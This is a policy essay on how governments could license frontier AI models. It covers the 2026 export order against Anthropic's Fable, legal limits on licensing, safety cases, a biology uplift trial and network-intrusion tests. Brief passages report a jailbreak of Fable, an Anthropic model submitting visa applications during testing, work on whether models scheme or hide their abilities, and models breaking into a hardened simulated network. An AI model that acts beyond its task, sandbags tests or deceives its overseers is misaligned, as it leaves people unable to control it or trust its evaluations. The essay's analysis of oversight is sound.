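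The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws. The company said this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

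CEPA, a think tank, points out that the United States and Britain both reviewed Fable before its release. Taking part in this voluntary process gave Anthropic no protection afterwards. A licence usually gives its holder some protection, because an agency has to give reasons for withdrawing it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders choose between the two accounts.

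Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Another letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce therefore lifted the controls after Anthropic had promised to cooperate on releases, though the executive order had described such cooperation as voluntary.

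### Permission by request

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it had done so at the government's request. Sam Altman called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to a news report that the Center for American Progress cites. The government had delayed a frontier model by twelve days without issuing any public order that a court could examine.

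In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but did not publish it, so a developer outside the process could not find out what the government expected. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

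Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding.

To follow this up, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's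 science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The Force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the six companies agreed to dates for their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

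- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires one on 31 December has kept its promise even if the audit never ends. The companies still have reason to take these dates seriously, because they saw in June what the government could do to a company that refused a request.

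### Was using Fable an export?

The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that it had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. The letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

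Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable would serve. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That fits a frontier model better, but the government can still control only exports and similar transfers.

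The letter applied to foreigners living in the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The engineer would no longer count as foreign after becoming a US permanent resident or citizen.

A deemed export requires a "release", which in export law means revealing technology or source code to someone. A Fable user gets answers to questions but doesn't see the source code or the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could send Fable millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese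 laboratories of doing this. But people can also reverse engineer source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule does not cover those programs. Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that treating a chat with Fable as a release is "a considerable stretch".

Rozenshtein is kinder to the government and calls its authority plausible. The answer depends on what exactly the government is trying to control:

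| What the government controls | Whom this affects | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because the answers may be information needed to make or use controlled items |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak, because export law has not usually covered online software |

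In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety licence, because they do not apply to Americans. If Larkspur, the imaginary developer of the Heron model, checked the citizenship of every customer, it could receive the same letter and still serve an American criminal. Anthropic had to shut down completely only because it could not tell its American users from the others. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so there may be nothing left to control once a developer has published a model's weights.

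The government could have tried emergency sanctions powers, which cover more kinds of transactions. But Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Supreme Court also read the statute behind these powers narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the president could not use it to impose tariffs.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the judge no longer had a ban to lift.

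### Licensing without a statute

The critics have different politics. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the practice de facto licensing. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for AI companies every time someone finds a vulnerability. Even people who want strict oversight objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer had backed every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, called export control the "least answerable instrument" available.

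Much of their complaint is about missing standards. Anthropic suspects that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. A published standard could distinguish trivial jailbreaks from serious ones, so companies would not have to guess how officials will react.

Export control orders are also hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's powers, but it usually cannot ask a court to decide whether the agency's reasons were sound.

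This leaves a lot of room for favouritism. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or one that holds up a company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested.

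None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. The government also delayed OpenAI's model two weeks later, and according to Sacks, it made a request to Anthropic before issuing the order. But the secrecy makes it very hard to tell a sincere security decision from a political one, which is a serious problem even if the officials acted in good faith.

There is still a reasonable case for emergency action. A model with hundreds of millions of users can do damage within hours, and the government may know about threats that it cannot disclose. Congress could take years to act. The government can also restore a model that it wrongly blocked, whereas nobody can reverse a successful attack on a hospital. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

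This argument supports a short interruption while officials investigate, but gives much less support to routine approval of new models, as happened with GPT-5.6. It also supports legislation. Just Security's analysis points out that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to send private letters to individual companies. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, would replace these letters with a statutory review agency with emergency powers, proper funding and safeguards against capture by industry. Anthropic also wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

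A licensing law would still leave some room for abuse. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and officials could make the same request under any licensing law. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring officials to put such requests in writing, report them to Congress and publish them after a fixed period.

### Is releasing a model speech?

The First Amendment is the least predictable obstacle to a licensing statute. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

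The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the government controlled exports of encryption software and required a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in 1999. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, that they faced no firm deadline and that applicants could not go to court. Anthropic could have raised similar objections to the June letter, which relied on a later version of the same regulations. But the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the 1999 ruling is not binding precedent.

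Appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Under that approach, courts consider what the code can do only when deciding how much regulation to allow. In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected this approach in a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the court required additional signs of expression before the First Amendment would apply. Defense Distributed publishes the files and filed the petition to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

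A model's weights would probably get no First Amendment protection under the Third Circuit's approach, because nobody reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a decent claim to protection under the Sixth Circuit's approach. A model's answers look much more like speech, and people also have a right to receive information. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

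Courts could uphold a licensing law even if the First Amendment does apply. They give the government more freedom to regulate what a program does than what it expresses. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok to find a new owner or leave the American market, because Congress's worry about Chinese access to users' data was unrelated to what those users said.

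A licence that depends on whether Heron can break into company networks is therefore much safer legally than one that depends on its political answers. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". A statute should explicitly forbid such conditions. Biology is a harder case than hacking because the danger often lies in the information itself. Measuring how much a model helps someone carry out an attack would be legally safer than listing forbidden topics.

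Free speech law could also shift the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. This almost reverses the burden in an ordinary licence. If *Freedman* applied in full, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would have to become something like a short waiting period, after which Larkspur could release Heron unless the government had gone to court. The rule may be less demanding for AI. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, three justices would have dropped the government's duty to go to court because officials were not judging the content of particular works. They still insisted on firm deadlines and prompt access to a judge.

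Both the free-speech argument against checking models before release and the safety argument for it are strongest for open-weight models. Publishing weights is more like publishing a book than running an online service is, and it can't be undone. Congress could reduce the risk of losing all its rules in court by writing separate ones for hosted services and published weights, with a clause that keeps one set in force if judges strike down the other. A licence for training would avoid the question of publication, although developers could compare it to the licences governments once required for printing presses.

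### How clearly Congress would have to speak

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation before they let an agency decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a little-used provision to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. A challenger could make the same argument against using a 2018 export law to decide which AI models Americans may use. The government would answer that courts usually defer to the president on national security. That answer has become weaker since the tariff case, in which three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the dispute involved foreign trade and a declared emergency.

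An explicit licensing statute would largely solve this problem, because a court could hardly say that the agency had invented the power if Congress had written that nobody may release a covered model without a licence. The agency would have more trouble later, when it tried to extend the law to systems that Congress had not foreseen. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency merely because a law is ambiguous. If a statute covered "advanced AI" without defining it, a court would decide for itself whether that included a small model specialised in biology. Congress can avoid this by naming the dangers it wants to address and expressly allowing the agency to update the definition.

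Congress must also give the agency some guidance, which lawyers call an "intelligible principle". The courts have accepted very loose principles, including an instruction to license broadcasters in the "public interest", so a standard based on catastrophic risk would probably pass. Relying on independent verification organisations is legally riskier, because Congress generally cannot give government power to private bodies. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculated the charges, partly because a federal commission remained in control. A verifier that advises an official, as under the MONITOR Act, is therefore more likely to be upheld than one whose refusal automatically blocks a release.

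### Court review and fair procedure

If Congress kept a licensing agency subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer could ask a court to overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or lacked adequate reasons. Developers would probably not win often. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and frontier AI fits that description well. Review would mainly force the agency to write down its reasons and apply them consistently, which would have made the June order much easier to judge.

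The speed of an appeal matters more for AI than for most industries. If a regulator wrongly refuses Heron in March 2027 and a court reverses the decision in March 2028, Larkspur wins the case, but Heron may already be obsolete. An appeal is useful only if the statute sets short deadlines for both the regulator and the judges, and sends cases directly to an appeals court that can examine classified evidence.

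The Fifth Amendment separately requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June 2026 because, by its account, the government shared its evidence only verbally and the letter gave no details.

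Courts protect existing rights more strongly than hopes of getting new ones. Larkspur would therefore have a better claim if the government suspended its licence than if the government refused its first application. In a real emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing, as long as the hearing follows soon. The temporary emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act are consistent with this. An emergency power with no expiry date would be much easier to challenge in court and to abuse.

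### What would happen to state laws

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The president needs a federal statute that overrides it or a court ruling that it is invalid. The administration has already gone to court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

A federal licence could displace state rules even if Congress did not intend it to. Suppose the federal regulator approves Heron and California then orders Larkspur to withdraw it. Larkspur would argue that a state cannot forbid what the federal government has specifically allowed. If the statute did not address the question, judges would have to guess what Congress wanted, and companies could spend years in court. Congress could state in the statute either that the federal licence is a minimum, which would protect stronger state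 laws, or that it is the only requirement, which would give companies a single national standard.

The choice also affects the risk of political abuse. If states cannot set their own rules, one federal department decides how strictly to treat every model, and states could not intervene if it cleared a dangerous model from a favoured company. Separate state rules limit that danger but could require a developer to satisfy as many as fifty authorities. Congress could compromise by leaving the release decision to the federal regulator while letting states keep their laws on disclosure, incident reports and liability.

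States could create their own licences if Congress did nothing. The federal major questions doctrine would not apply to them, but the First Amendment would. Companies could also argue that a state was unlawfully burdening business in the rest of the country, although the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states.

### Legal powers in Europe and Britain

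The EU already has the statute that the June order lacked. Its AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall models, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission restricts a model, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding. A developer can challenge a restriction in the EU's courts, which would consider whether it was proportionate to the danger. But the EU would have to amend the Act to require permission before release.

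Britain's Parliament could pass a licensing law with fewer constitutional difficulties than Congress. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can declare that it conflicts with human rights and review how ministers use their powers under it. Ministers can already control exports of sensitive technology and, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, block the purchase of a company or intellectual property if the purchase threatens national security. Neither power would let them require an American developer to prove that a model is safe before offering it to the British public.

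## What is a safety case, and who could judge one?

A regulator with the legal power to refuse a model would still need a basis for its decision. One option is the safety case, which Gary Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023. In a safety case, the developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Someone else reviews the argument, and an official decides whether it is good enough.

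### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, companies usually followed detailed design rules. A company could follow every rule and still overlook a danger that no rule covered. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against this approach, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Regulations introduced in 1992 required offshore operators to write safety cases, and railway operators later had to do the same. In these industries a regulator had to approve the case before a company could get its licence.

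In a safety case, the developer must both present test results and explain why they show that the system is safe enough. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Safety cases therefore suit the approval and licence rungs of the ladder, where the developer must persuade the regulator.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the first detailed accounts of how safety cases could work for advanced AI. Buhl and colleagues then compared them with fixed rules and concluded that safety cases suit frontier AI better, because nobody yet knows which precautions work, rules go out of date quickly, and developers know more than officials. But safety cases are harder to judge consistently. An official can check China's pass marks with a calculator, while two officials could disagree about the same safety case, and one of them could favour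 a company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested asking for a safety case even before a large training run.

Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and has since published templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

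### Writing a case for Heron

Suppose a regulator asks Larkspur to show that Heron gives novices no material help towards a biological weapon. Larkspur first has to define its terms. Studies disagree about who counts as a novice and what to compare the model with, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In their own study, for Amazon, they defined a novice in biology as someone who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. They compared the model with a search engine and considered only attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties. They called help "material" if it led to a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size.

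Larkspur uses these definitions in its top claim. The case covers Heron on Larkspur's own servers for one year and assumes that nobody steals the model's weights. Larkspur promises a new case if it trains Heron much further.

Larkspur can argue for the claim in two ways. In an inability argument, it claims that Heron could not give the help even if someone removed every safeguard. In a safeguards argument, it accepts that Heron could help but claims that filters, monitoring and account bans would stop a novice from getting that help. The difference matters most if the weights leak. A true inability argument still holds after a leak, but a safeguards argument does not, because anyone with the weights can switch off Larkspur's filters. For the same reason, a developer that publishes its weights can hardly use a safeguards argument.

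Larkspur first argues that its system is unable to cause serious harm, following the steps that Clymer and colleagues describe. Since nobody can safely ask volunteers to build a weapon, the argument relies on harmless "proxy" tasks that need similar skills. A good safety case also lists the known ways its argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| What Larkspur claims | Evidence | Possible defeater |
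|---|---|---|
| A novice attacker would have to do difficult laboratory work | Experts' study of possible attacks | The experts missed an easier route |
| The proxy tasks need the same skills | Biologists' comparison of the tasks with an attack | Someone could succeed at an attack but fail the tasks |
| AI gives novices little help with the tasks | A randomised trial | The trial was too small, or participants used AI badly |
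| The trial's result applies to Heron | Heron's biology scores beside those of the models in the trial | Heron is better at biology |
| The claim will hold for a year | Forecasts, and monitoring after release | New software or more skilful users get more out of Heron |

### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

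The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those safeguards.

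Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a statistically significant difference. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Larkspur could truthfully quote the headline result in its safety case, but the trial does not rule out that AI more than doubled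 a novice's chances.

Studies of computer-based work found that AI helped far more. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Hong trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade attack plans written by novices, and confirmed material help from AI only for radiological weapons.

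There are two main explanations for why models that did so well on written tests helped so little in the lab. One is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The other is that the models gave bad advice. In a reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' transcripts and found frequent errors. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right.

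Whether Larkspur can use the trial depends largely on which explanation is right. If poor manual skill was the main barrier, the result might still hold for Heron. If bad advice was an important barrier, that barrier will keep shrinking as models improve. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and this objection is a defeater for the first claim in Larkspur's argument.

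### Why the inability argument fails

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. When Larkspur releases Heron in March 2027, the evidence will be eighteen months old. Models have changed a great deal since the trial. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI examined one of its latest models in November 2026. One test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. In another, it had to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

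To apply the old trial to Heron, Larkspur would have to show that Heron is no better at biology than the models of mid-2025. Heron almost certainly is better, so a careful reviewer should reject the inability argument. This would mean only that Larkspur had failed to show that Heron is safe, not that Heron is dangerous, but that is enough to refuse a licence when the developer has the burden of persuasion.

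Larkspur could pay for a new trial, but the laboratory work alone would take two months, and Hong and colleagues needed another six to publish. By then Larkspur might have replaced Heron. A regulator could reduce the delay by keeping a trial running on the newest models available and using quick question-and-answer tests to see whether the next model was much better than the last one in the trial. That would still leave a gap of months.

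Otherwise Larkspur has to rely on its safeguards, which requires different evidence. Repeating the Hong trial with the filters switched on would be of limited use, because growing ordinary cells and making a harmless virus might not trigger them. Larkspur would need to have skilled people try to trick Heron into giving dangerous help, record how long they took, and prove that it could spot a new trick and block it quickly. It would also need to show that Heron's weights were secure, since the whole argument depends on that.

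A case like this could have helped in the dispute over the Fable jailbreak if Anthropic had stated before release which kinds of jailbreak would invalidate its argument.

### Who could review it

Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They produced a single round of comments, with little help from the company.

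The reviewers found serious gaps. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

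Suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and each model needs separate safety cases for biology, hacking and loss of control. If each case took four person-months to review, reviewing them all once would take 20 people working full time for a year. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $6 million, or 40% of the $15 million budget that Sexton reports for CAISI. That is a lot for CAISI but very little for Congress or the AI industry. A team of six working full time could review a case in about three weeks, so speed need not be a problem either.

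Finding the 20 people would be harder. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case included specialists in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, and some of them had never worked on a safety case before. A biology case would also need virologists. Few people know both AI and safety engineering well. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without many of the methods. In one published template, for example, the researchers attached evidence directly to a claim with no argument connecting them. Buhl and colleagues think regulators may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract the right people.

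Private assessors would add capacity, but developers could favour lenient ones. This risk applies both under the FRONTIER Act and to the outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire. Aviation regulators have gone further and let some of Boeing's own employees check its aircraft on the government's behalf.

The cautionary example for safety cases is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for thirty years. The independent adviser had approved their work without reading the manufacturer's reports. A regulator could make this kind of approval less likely by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer for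 the assessment.

Even a diligent, independent assessor can do little with only the finished document. To check the inability argument for Heron, the assessor would need a version without filters and permission to train it further. Clymer and colleagues explain that a model may have abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal, and that some advanced models might deliberately hide theirs. Training the model on good examples of a task is one way to uncover such abilities. The assessor could do this on Larkspur's computers, without taking away a copy of the weights that someone might steal.

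The assessor would also need internal records. If Larkspur ran twelve biology tests and cited only the nine with reassuring results, the assessor could learn about the other three only from the records. They might also show that Larkspur's biologists had doubts. Larkspur has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of the information Heron can provide about weapons could help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers state publicly what kind of evidence they are withholding and show the evidence itself to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

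### Objections to safety cases

A developer trying to show that its model is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that reviewers may then miss what the safety case leaves out. Clymer and colleagues propose having an independent team write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

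The review of Google DeepMind's safety case suggests that an opposing team is still worth funding. The company had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers, whose job was to prove the company wrong, looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. The update did enormous damage even though nobody had hidden anything, a possibility the company had not addressed.

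Another objection is that safety cases encourage paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a document that rubber-stamps a decision, and they think AI developers risk producing one because developers usually write the case after building the model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Under this approach, Larkspur would start Heron's safety case before training, record which biology data it left out and why, and update the case after release. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting early.

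This advice is good but limited, because engineers understand why a well-designed engine holds together, whereas nobody can yet work out from Heron's training data exactly what it will be able to do. A safety case for Heron therefore has to rely more on tests than one in aviation does. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries, although most practitioners believe they do.

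The most serious problem is that nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a model's deployment period. If that period is a year, their figure allows 10,000 times as much risk. Google DeepMind has said that society should decide which harms count as severe, but society has not done so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and lists the criteria for acceptable risk among the questions to settle.

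British safety regulation partly avoids the need for a single number. Regulators forbid risks above an upper limit and accept those below a lower one. In between, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Larkspur might have to spend $1 million on a second filter, for instance, but not withdraw Heron to remove a tiny remaining danger. Someone must still set the upper limit and estimate the risk. The approach also works badly for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite and dominate the calculation.

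A regulator could instead set the limit on something it can measure, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate in a trial. It would then need to know how that relates to real danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough estimate. Forecasters thought that if a future version of the Hong trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Using such estimates, legislators could choose how much extra risk to tolerate, and the regulator could work out the maximum score that keeps within it. The estimates are partly guesswork, but the regulator could publish and revise them, and Larkspur would know what it had to show before it started training its next model.

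## Can tests before release show that a model is safe?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. If Heron breaks into a test network, Larkspur knows that Heron can break into at least some networks. If Heron fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Good behaviour is even harder to establish, because a model that follows its instructions in a thousand tests may ignore them in a situation no tester thought of.

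The burden of proof matters a great deal. A regulator can prove that a model is dangerous with one convincing bad result, but a developer who has to prove that it is safe needs many good results and a reason to believe they will hold after release.

### A network with no planted way in

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published strong evidence of a dangerous ability from tests of three OpenAI models. The models had to break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, and experts had reviewed its security design (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

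| Model | Release | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

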